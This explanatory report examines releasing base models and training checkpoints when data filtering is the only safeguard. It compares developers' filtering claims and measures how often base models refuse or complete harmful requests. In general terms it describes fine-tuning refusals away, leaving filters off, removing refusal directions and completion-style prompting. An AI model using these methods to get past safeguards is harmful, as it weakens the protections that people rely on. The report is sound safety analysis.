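# Releasing base models and training checkpoints when data filtering is the only safeguard

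## What are base models and training checkpoints, and which safeguards do they lack?

A base model is a language model after its first and longest phase of training, before its developer trains it to act as an assistant. An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Most people never use either one, because chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models that have been trained further to answer questions, hold conversations and refuse some requests. Some developers nonetheless publish base models and checkpoints for anyone to download. These releases have almost none of a commercial chatbot's protections. The remaining protections come from what the developer did to the training data, chiefly pretraining data filtering, which removes documents on hazardous subjects before the model trains on them.

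### How developers make a language model

A language model has a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn text into more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, divides development into stages. Developers collect and clean data, pretrain the model, post-train it, combine it with other software, release it and then monitor its use.

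In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, papers, code and other text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Formally, it minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. This objective contains no term for helpfulness or harm, so a weapons manual counts for as much as a cookery book of the same length. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the resulting model to an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine in its post on the *persona selection model*.

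Towards the end of pretraining, many developers cut the share of general web text in the data and raise the share of code, science and worked reasoning. According to *ReMiT* (2026), they also lower the learning rate quickly during this phase, so that each step changes the weights less than the one before. This phase is called mid-training, or annealing. "Mid-training" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. A model that has been through mid-training still counts as a base model.

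Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, and often on pairs of better and worse answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Post-training also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

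The Olmo 3 models, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, show how the stages of training compare in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. For the larger of the two models, these three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine days.

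A run of that length crashes now and then, so the developer saves the weights at intervals in order to resume. Each saved copy is a working but unfinished model. Many developers keep these files private, but some publish a selection. *Trinity Large* describes three models that the American company Arcee AI released from a single run. TrueBase is the model after 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate came down; Base is the model after the full 17 trillion; and Preview has had light post-training. The release described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) includes checkpoints from every major stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

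The downloader receives files of numbers, the settings needed to run them and usually a page of documentation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger of its two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download, run and alter) at 60.8 GiB, small enough for a single 80 GB processor. Developers rarely release the training data, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most of these releases. A downloader can therefore test what a model produces, but usually cannot inspect what its developer filtered out.

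### Continuing a text and answering a question

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* illustrates the difference with a harmless prompt: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, which had no instruction training, continued with similar requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a post-trained successor, began to explain that people went to the moon.

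A line like that could easily appear in a list of similar lines, on an exercise sheet for example, so GPT-3 continued the list. Neither output is a malfunction, and the two models differ much more in propensity (how they tend to behave) than in what they have learned about the moon. If a base model's prompt already contains questions with answers, the model will probably answer the next question. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses this method, putting three worked question-and-answer pairs before the test question because base models do not reliably follow bare instructions. Anthropic also notes that a model can serve as a rudimentary assistant straight after pretraining.

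Models learn the chat format in post-training. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small base model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so the experiments used plain text instead. This difficulty will put off casual users, but it won't stop anyone willing to write the prompt differently.

The boundary between base and post-trained models is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for later training. Arcee AI says that most "base" releases contain some instruction data, and offers TrueBase as an exception. Two models labeled "base" may therefore behave quite differently, and the label alone doesn't show whether the training data included examples of refusal.

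### Which safeguard belongs to which stage

Data filtering is the first safeguard, applied before the model is trained. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed harmful content from the pretraining data, focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. Any effect of this filtering is built into the weights, so every copy of them has it.

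Refusal training comes after pretraining and serves a different purpose from data filtering. OpenAI used post-training to teach gpt-oss to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things, and to keep refusing when users try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. This training makes the model less likely to give an answer, but the knowledge needed to answer can still be in the weights. A base model has not had this training.

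The third safeguard is outside the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers handles every request, so it can add input and output filters, which are programs that check requests and replies and block harmful ones. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the company can also monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards and discontinue the model.

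All of these controls work only when requests pass through the company's systems. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run them on a private machine, where the developer cannot see the requests. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and OpenAI tells businesses that in some settings they will need to rebuild the protections of its hosted products themselves. But users can leave the filter off, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. If another firm offers a published base model through its own monitored service, its monitoring covers only that service.

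| What the user has | Data filtering | Refusal training | Provider's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded intermediate checkpoint from pretraining | If the developer filtered | No | No |
| Downloaded base model | If the developer filtered | No, apart from any refusals in the mid-training data | No |
| Downloaded post-trained model | If the developer filtered | Usually, until someone trains it away | No |
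| Access through a provider's interface | If the developer filtered | Usually | Usually |

### What changes once the weights are public

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data to fit it to a task. It costs far less than pretraining. A hospital can fine-tune a model to work with medical notes, and another user can fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

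The second use takes little effort. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that fine-tuning on ordinary, benign data can erode it by accident. A determined user can therefore remove the refusals from a published post-trained model, which makes it much like a published base model in that respect, since a base model has none. The difference still matters for someone who just downloads a model and types in a question.

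Filtering is more likely to remain effective after a model's weights are published, because it aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of them in the first place. The research group EleutherAI argues in *Deep Ignorance* that a model entirely ignorant of a dangerous subject is unlikely to help with it, even if it never refuses. EleutherAI also considers refusal training and input filters plausible only where users can reach the model solely through an interface the developer monitors. Based on recent tests, Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences now available for open weights, but they caution that a filtered model can still use hazardous material that someone gives it. They also note that research has not established which training texts produce which capabilities, so a developer cannot be certain what to remove.

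Mistakes are permanent once a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but no user has to install it. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but if it releases the model and then discovers that its filter missed a category of documents, every existing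 copy keeps what the model learned from them.

### Why researchers and developers want them

Many of the usual arguments for open weights also apply to post-trained models. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, outsiders can examine the model, and people who could never afford to train one can build on it. These benefits are considerable, but they are not by themselves a reason to publish the base version. The case for releasing base models and checkpoints in particular is narrower and starts with their use in research.

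A series of training checkpoints can show when a model acquired an ability and from which data, which is hard to tell from the finished model alone. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training to trace the order in which skills emerged. This was possible only because the developers of OLMo, Pythia and a few other families had published their checkpoints. *Pythia* (2023) also lets researchers match each checkpoint with the exact data the model had seen by then. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines post-training in a similar way, comparing six base models with their post-trained versions and, for three of them, following the change through each stage. Research on data filtering also needs base models. To measure what a filter does, EleutherAI had to train otherwise identical models with and without it and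 compare them before any refusal training could blur the result.

The second reason is adaptation. Bengio and colleagues mention that downstream developers adapt open models to under-resourced minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. If developers start from a post-trained model, they inherit its chat format and conversational style along with its abilities. Arcee AI's model card for *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* lists fine-tuning for a particular domain "from a clean base" among the intended uses. Starting from a base model also saves developers the longest part of the work, which took 47 of 56 days for the larger Olmo 3 model.

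Base models may also recall facts better than their post-trained versions. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that a base model completing sentences scored 0.116 higher than its instruction-tuned version did through the chat interface, and that it scored higher on every type of fact. The chat version had a detailed prompt with worked examples, so poor prompting is an unlikely explanation. The tests did not include hazardous facts. If the pattern extends to those, a developer who measures only the post-trained model will underestimate what the base model can supply.

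Finally, some users want to be free of another firm's choices about tone, style and permitted subjects. A base model has no built-in guardrails or stylistic preferences, as VentureBeat (2025) explained in its coverage of what followed the release of gpt-oss. OpenAI had published gpt-oss only in post-trained form, and within two weeks Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, had fine-tuned the smaller model back towards base-like behaviour and put the result online. Novelists and researchers who study memorisation have legitimate uses for such a model, but the lack of built-in constraints that they value also worries safety researchers. On its card for TrueBase, Arcee AI gives the absence of early alignment stages as part of its rationale for the release and warns, under known limitations, that the model is "not aligned for safety".

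## Which developers publish them, and what do they say they filtered?

Anyone who downloads a base model usually has to rely on what the developer says it removed from the training data. That account may be a few sentences in a technical report, and "filtering" can refer to several operations. Most of these are meant to remove junk, private details or abuse, and would do little to keep a model from learning weapons-related biology or chemistry.

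### Four kinds of filtering

Quality filtering removes text that would make the model perform worse, such as spam, duplicated pages and garbled formatting. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta gave the Llama 2 chat model a description of its requirements, used it to label whether web documents met them, and trained a classifier on the labels to filter data for Llama 3. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that Alibaba combined scores from models with human review for its early Qwen models. This kind of filter isn't designed to detect dangerous content. A clearly written virology paper will probably pass, and its share of the remaining text will increase as the filter removes junk.

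Developers filter out personal data so that the model cannot repeat private people's addresses or identity numbers. The simplest method is to drop every website that holds a lot of such information. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google removed certain personal information and other sensitive data from the training set of its first Gemma models, and also used a mixture of simple rules and classifiers to remove unsafe and low-quality text.

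Developers usually filter toxic and sexual content with a blocklist. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a model family from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes its blocklists in unusual detail. The developers compiled about 13 million unsafe domains and 36,289 unsafe words for a first pass, which they kept separate from quality filtering. They targeted toxic and pornographic text, which they say can hurt performance and make unsafe output more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that domain lists and keyword matching can remove a large amount of data by accident, and describes carefully written rules as a compromise.

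Hazardous technical knowledge is harder to find, because the documents may be polite, accurate and hosted by a university. EleutherAI tried to remove this material in its *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Its stronger filter removed every document flagged by a list of terms, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. A weaker version treated the pretraining data identically but passed the flagged mid-training documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of mid-training documents.

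The categories of abusive content and technical material overlap somewhat. A list of harmful domains could easily include a website about homemade explosives, for example. But removing abuse mainly affects how likely a model is to produce abuse, whereas removing technical material is an attempt to limit what the model knows. A developer can remove abuse very thoroughly without trying to remove technical material.

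### Llama: from very little filtering to filtering by website

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 as both base and chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company left out certain sites known to contain a lot of personal information about private individuals, and did no additional filtering. Meta said it filtered so little because it wanted the model to be useful for a wide range of tasks, including classifying hate speech, which requires some exposure to it. It also wanted to avoid erasing some demographic groups from the data by over-scrubbing, and had observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour afterwards.

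Independent research supports the first two points. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of filters meant to reduce harm, cites a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at classifying toxicity. It also cites work by Dodge and colleagues in which filtering C4, a widely used web dataset, was associated with a reduction in terms that describe vulnerable groups. Meta's third point depends on later safety training, so it doesn't help someone who uses the base model as it is. Meta acknowledged this, writing that Llama 2 models should be deployed "only after significant safety tuning is applied," but it can't make anyone do that tuning once the weights are public.

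Meta also measured how much toxic text it had left in. In a random tenth of the corpus, it used a hate-speech classifier to score each line of the English documents, then averaged the line scores for each document. About 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or more out of 1. Averaging can hide a toxic passage in a long, otherwise ordinary document, so this figure counts only documents that are toxic overall.

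On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model generates toxic text, the four Llama 2 base models did so in 21% to 26% of cases, about as often as Llama 1. Meta speculated that its light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did no better than its competitors. These results can't confirm that, because rates also varied within model families. The Llama 2 models differed by almost five percentage points despite sharing a filtering policy, and the rival Falcon models ranged from 14.5% for the small one to 23.4% for the large one. To isolate the filter's effect, Meta would have had to train a second Llama 2 on filtered data.

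All of these arguments concern abusive language and don't apply well to technical hazards. A firm that moderates comments needs a model trained on hate speech, but very few users need a general-purpose model trained on detailed weapons material. Someone building a classifier for dangerous biology might.

Meta filtered more for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes filters for websites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal information, domains ranked as harmful under various Meta safety standards, and known adult sites. Meta applied similar filters to text in other languages. The paper does not specify the safety standards, which may well cover sites about weapons. But the filters remove whole websites, and no such ranking would exclude the scientific journals that contain much of the biology that worries security experts. Meta again published base and post-trained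 versions, as it did in April 2025 for Scout and Maverick, the two Llama 4 models it released.

### Meta's 2026 models

Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons to "pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails." It is hard to read this as anything but a claim to have filtered out hazardous technical knowledge. The post does not specify which subjects Meta filtered, how it did so, or what share of documents it removed. It also partly credits the filter for refusals, which normally come from post-training.

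Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lets readers judge how much the model still knew. Meta concluded that, before mitigations, Muse Spark reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. The version Meta rated had presumably been pretrained on filtered data. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, Muse Spark scored 88.4%, against 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta also tested the model on tasks based on the practical obstacles that stop real attackers, and graders rated its help as possibly or likely enabling on at least half of the tasks in each group.

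Meta's filtering still left Muse Spark with knowledge of the subjects tested. The filter may have targeted a narrower range of material than the tests covered, and nobody outside Meta can say how much worse the results would have been without it, because they have no unfiltered copy of the model to compare. Meta says it reduces the risk through refusals, measures against persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users, and notes that this list is incomplete. These defences are reasonable for a hosted assistant, but a developer can't monitor people who download a model and run it themselves.

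Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Meta released a new open-weight model on August 10 and planned more, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower US barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Muse Glimmer, which dates from the same month, is a model with 30 billion parameters (individual weights) that Meta distilled from Muse Spark, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate that larger model. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, provides a copy of Meta's model card as *Muse Glimmer 30B*. The released files include the full weights, two compressed versions, a helper model that speeds up generation and an image encoder, but no base model.

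The card lists safety examples, reinforcement learning that penalises policy violations, and synthetic data about handling private information as mitigations during training. It doesn't mention pretraining filters. Meta may have filtered the data without saying so, and some of the effect of Muse Spark's filter could have carried over through distillation. Meta said it considered the release safe because Muse Glimmer performed about as well as other models of its size on the chemical and biological tests, and worse than larger open-weight models.

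In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of the formerly closed flagship. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model had additional safety post-training because open weights carry risks of their own, and that it met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement refers readers to a model card for detailed results and does not itself mention base weights or pretraining filters. It also recommends a tool for tuning the model further. PyTorch describes the tool as supporting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which can weaken safety post-training.

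Under EU disclosure rules, a developer could fully describe how it removed illegal content without saying whether it had filtered hazardous science. A paper on how a pathogen spreads, for example, is legal to publish and read. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), prepared for the EU, puts the text data for Muse Spark at more than 10 trillion tokens. Under the heading on removing illegal content, Meta refers to cleaning, filtering and ratings, and to "proactive measures" against the inclusion of illegal material.

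### Google, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek

Google publishes its Gemma models, including Gemma 3 (2025), in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. It is one of the few developers to connect filtering with the release of base weights. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, which Google intended to make harmful output less likely from both the pretrained and the fine-tuned checkpoints. Google also gave the fine-tuned checkpoints safety training.

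Google is less clear about which subjects it filtered. Just before that statement, it lists the kinds of output its safety policies are meant to prevent: child sexual abuse material, harmful disclosure of personal information, hate speech, dangerous or malicious content, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. "Dangerous" here includes instructions for harmful activities, which could extend to weapons. But these policies cover what the fine-tuned models write, and Google does not say that it used the same list to choose which documents to remove.

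In the Qwen3 family of April 2025, Alibaba published base weights for only the six smaller models, the largest being a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter one that uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. It released the 32-billion and 235-billion models only after post-training. The most capable Qwen3 models therefore reach the public with some refusal training, and users who want a Qwen3 base model have to use a weaker one. Safety may not be the reason Alibaba withheld the larger base models, since releasing them would also help competitors.

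Two other Chinese developers have published base weights at full scale. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, in both base and post-trained form in July 2025. DeepSeek released the base versions of V3 in December 2024 and V3.1 in August 2025.

For these two families, the post-trained weights may not be much safer on biology than the base weights. Meta tested several systems on 501 prompts about dangerous biology. Its own assistant refused 98.0% of them, though that figure is somewhat favorable to Meta because it is for a hosted product with extra safeguards. Kimi K2.5, a successor to K2, refused 21.2%, and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on the V3 base model, refused 13.3%. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 refused far more of Meta's chemical-weapons prompts, at 86.6% and 66.1% respectively. Still, if a post-trained model answers four out of five hazardous biology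 requests, the contents of its training data matter almost as much as they would for the base model.

### Pythia, OLMo and checkpoints from every stage

Developers fairly often publish a finished base model, but they rarely publish the checkpoints from its training. EleutherAI set the pattern for releasing checkpoints in 2023 with Pythia, a group of research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on public data. It released 154 checkpoints for each model. The models were small even for that time.

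The Allen Institute for AI has applied the same approach to much larger models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used seven checkpoints from the first training stage of each of the two Olmo 3 sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The earliest is step 0, when the weights are still random. Each later step is one weight update, which covers about 8.4 million tokens for the larger model. Its step 60,000 comes after about 500 billion tokens, and step 656,000, the end of the stage, after about 5.5 trillion. The smaller model trains on half as many tokens per step, so it reaches 500 billion at about step 119,000. Users can therefore pick two models of different sizes that were trained on the same amount of text.

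The later stages are public too. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the OLMo models used in its experiments in autumn 2026. For each size, it lists the base model, then a version trained on example answers, then one trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and then the final assistant. None of these models was gated, so users did not have to request access or accept terms on the hosting site first. The newest model on the list, Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, is built on the same base model as Olmo 3.

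Developers commonly build on other developers' base models, so one developer's filtering decisions also affect models made by others. For example, the Allen Institute built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1, and a team at Hugging Face built Zephyr on a base model from the French company Mistral. These later models keep what the base model learned from the data its developer left in, unless someone removes it.

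The Allen Institute also publishes the data that it trained Olmo 3 on. An outsider with the resources to search trillions of tokens can check directly for a given subject, which gives better evidence than any statement about filtering.

The staged releases also show why developers should specify which data they filtered. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 23.5 on a group of mathematics tests at the end of pretraining and 59.8 after mid-training, which used less than 2% of the data. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on how-to procedures, found a similar jump for the smallest OLMo 2 model, from 1.59 at the end of pretraining to 6.39 after mid-training. The final assistant scored slightly lower, at 5.96.

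These tests cover mathematics and ordinary instructions, and dangerous skills may not follow the same curve. But mid-training mixes contain a lot of scientific material, and if developers filter only the first stage, a modest number of hazardous documents could enter when the model learns most per token. EleutherAI filtered both stages and gave a figure for each. Google's Gemma 2 report refers to filtering "pre-training data" but doesn't specify whether that includes the late, high-quality mix.

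### Who claims to have removed hazardous knowledge

The table covers the releases above for which there is a filtering statement, together with Meta's two open-weight models of 2026.

| Model and date | Base weights | Intermediate checkpoints | Subjects filtered | Stage filtered | Measured effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Yes | No | Sites with much personal data | Pretraining | None; Meta measured toxicity but had no filtered copy |
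| Gemma, early 2024 | Yes | No | Personal and sensitive data, unsafe text, low-quality text | Pretraining | None reported |
| Gemma 2, mid-2024 | Yes | No | "Safety filtering", subjects not itemised | Pretraining | None reported |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Yes | No | Personal data, adult sites, sites ranked harmful, low-quality text | Pretraining | None reported |
| *Deep Ignorance* models, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Hazardous biology | Pretraining and mid-training | Yes, against an unfiltered copy |
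| Muse Spark, April 2026 | No (closed at launch) | No | Implied: biological and chemical weapons | Pretraining | None in the launch post |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | None listed | None listed | Model card silent | Model card silent | None reported |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | None announced | None announced | Announcement silent | Announcement silent | None in the announcement |

Three developers say in these statements that they filtered hazardous technical knowledge: EleutherAI, Meta for Muse Spark, and OpenAI for gpt-oss. Only EleutherAI has published the filtered base models. OpenAI published gpt-oss after post-training, without the base versions. The large companies that did release base weights described filters for quality, privacy and offensive content, though Google's wording is broad and may also cover hazardous knowledge.

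Test scores show no obvious difference between the families either. In the results on the Unsloth page, Muse Glimmer answered 86.5% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, Google's Gemma 4 31B 85.9%, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B 84.8% and the much larger Kimi K3 89.1%. If any of these developers filtered biology heavily, these scores don't show it. However, multiple-choice questions are an imprecise measure, because a model can answer many of them correctly from general biology without having been trained on anything dangerous.

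Comparing the model with an unfiltered copy would give a much better answer, but requires paying for a second training run. EleutherAI could do this because it trained each model on only 550 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Olmo 3 used, and did not try to compete with the best models of similar size. It stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of its computing budget on the filtering experiments.

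## What does a base model do when asked for harmful help?

A base model has not been trained either to refuse or to help. Someone who types in a harmful request may get an answer, more requests of the same kind, rambling text that never answers, or a refusal. How often each happens depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the training data. A base model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it gives a useful answer.

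### Refusals and useful answers

The best-known measurement is in *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which tested three small base models on 100 harmful instructions. The models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. On average, they refused 48% of the instructions, while the matching chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so something about the harmful requests made refusal more likely.

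A program counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so it probably missed refusals that were worded differently. The 52% of replies not counted as refusals included many useless ones. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers changed the chat format, and LLaMA 1 sometimes repeated the instruction too.

Wording made an even larger difference to Pythia 12B, an EleutherAI research model. In a follow-up comment, Kissane and colleagues reported that it refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. When they added a short introduction describing a chat with a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them. Many of these were what they call incompetent refusals, in which the model replies that it does not understand or cannot help. They advise against reading much into the exact rates,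 since small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), a more recent paper, found a sharper difference between base and post-trained models in OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model family. The base model showed little refusal, while four versions from successive stages of post-training each refused nearly all the selected prompts. A developer can't assume that its own base model will behave like Qwen or like OLMo without testing it.

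Refusal rates are much easier to measure than answer quality, but a high rate can be misleading. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. Before the study's fine-tuning, the model had a perfect refusal rate. But a second model rated 96.2% of the responses as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality, and the tested model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. It looked safe mainly because it wrote Hausa badly, and this kind of accidental safety disappears as models improve. The study calls this the "base" model regardless of any earlier training, but the same problem arises with any weak base model.

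A fairer way to test a base model is to give it the opening of a harmful text and check whether it continues. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) converted existing sets of harmful requests into this form. Their ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter base model produced a harmful completion in 44% of cases. This is probably closer to a true compliance rate than any figure based on refusal phrases, although a harmful completion may be too vague or inaccurate to use.

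A base model is an unreliable source of harmful help for a casual user. This unreliability is not a safeguard, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further.

### Where the refusals come from

One likely cause of these refusals is chatbot text on the web. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people have since posted many of its replies online, including refusals. A model trained on those pages learns the refusal phrases too. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals closely resemble a chat model's.

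Chatbot text that leaked into training data can't be the only reason base models refuse harmful requests. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web data before ChatGPT existed, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia, which also learned from older text, sometimes refused too. Leaked chatbot text may still explain the style of recent refusals, and perhaps some of their frequency. LLaMA 1 usually refused in short, blunt statements, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations.

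Readers of the post suggested a simpler mechanism. Assistants in human writing often decline improper requests, so a model given the label "Assistant" may predict a refusal. One commenter added that a "henchman" would probably have fewer scruples. The mechanism fits Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% when the prompt described a polite assistant, though that introduction also changed several other things.

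Instruction data in pretraining or mid-training is the other main candidate explanation for refusals. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes adding instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models to the pretraining mix. Google filtered Gemma 2's data for safety, which may have made refusals a more likely continuation of a harmful request. After a comment from Lawrence Chan, Kissane and colleagues added this to their list of limitations. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* research models have the same complication, since Flan, a collection of instruction data, made up about 17% of their mid-training tokens.

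Later work supports these explanations only in part. Maini and colleagues deliberately put refusal dialogues and other safety material into pretraining, and the resulting base model completed far fewer harmful texts. This shows that pretraining data can shape a base model's willingness to comply, but not that stray chatbot replies did so in Gemma or Qwen. None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle that question, which is to train two base models that differ only in whether their data includes chatbot text.

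Kissane and colleagues also calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, which researchers call a refusal direction. Adding this direction to the base models' activity raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, even when the direction came from the chat version. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

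This did not hold for LLaMA 1, where removing the direction had little effect on the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested transfer the other way and found that refusal directions from base models worked poorly in post-trained ones. Post-training apparently reuses some of the base model's refusal mechanism and adds much that is new. A base model's refusals are a by-product of choices its developer made for other reasons, and the developer may not know that the model refuses.

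### Filtering meant to change behaviour

Training data may be able to make a base model refuse. Researchers have also tested several times whether removing abusive and harmful text from that data makes the model behave better, with mixed results.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) reported the earlier finding that toxicity filters make models worse at recognising toxicity in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of data. For the toxicity experiments, they used a classifier to score each web document from 0 to 1 and removed everything above a threshold. Depending on the threshold, this kept between 61% and 98% of the data. They then fine-tuned each model on the same tasks, so that any systematic difference would come from pretraining.

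Heavier filtering reduced how much toxic text the models wrote. But the strictest filter also lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%, although some of that drop may be due to the smaller amount of data. The models that detected toxicity best were trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

Longpre and colleagues also found that quality filters increased toxic output. Books, for example, scored high on quality but contained a lot of text that the classifier marked as toxic. Many developers filter mainly for quality, and one that filters only for quality may publish a more toxic base model than if it had not filtered at all.

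In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone later tries to correct the model. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text and added 0% to 25% text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance. The table gives toxicity scores on ToxiGen prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the clean model and the one with 10% 4chan text.

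| Correction after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained with 4chan text started out worse but ended up better under every correction, though fine-tuning on examples made little difference to either model. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with too few examples of toxicity stores the concept in a form that overlaps with unrelated ones, so suppressing it damages other abilities. More examples make the concept more distinct and easier to suppress. Supporting this explanation, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity identified toxic text more accurately in the model trained on 4chan.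 For most corrections, the benefit peaked when 4chan text made up around 10% to 15% of the training data. The models were small and trained on about 20 to 26 billion tokens, and Li and colleagues say that developers should work out the right proportion for their own models.

The first row of the table matters most for anyone releasing a base model. As in Meta's argument for filtering Llama 2 lightly, the benefit depends on correcting the model later, which someone who downloads the base model may not want to do.

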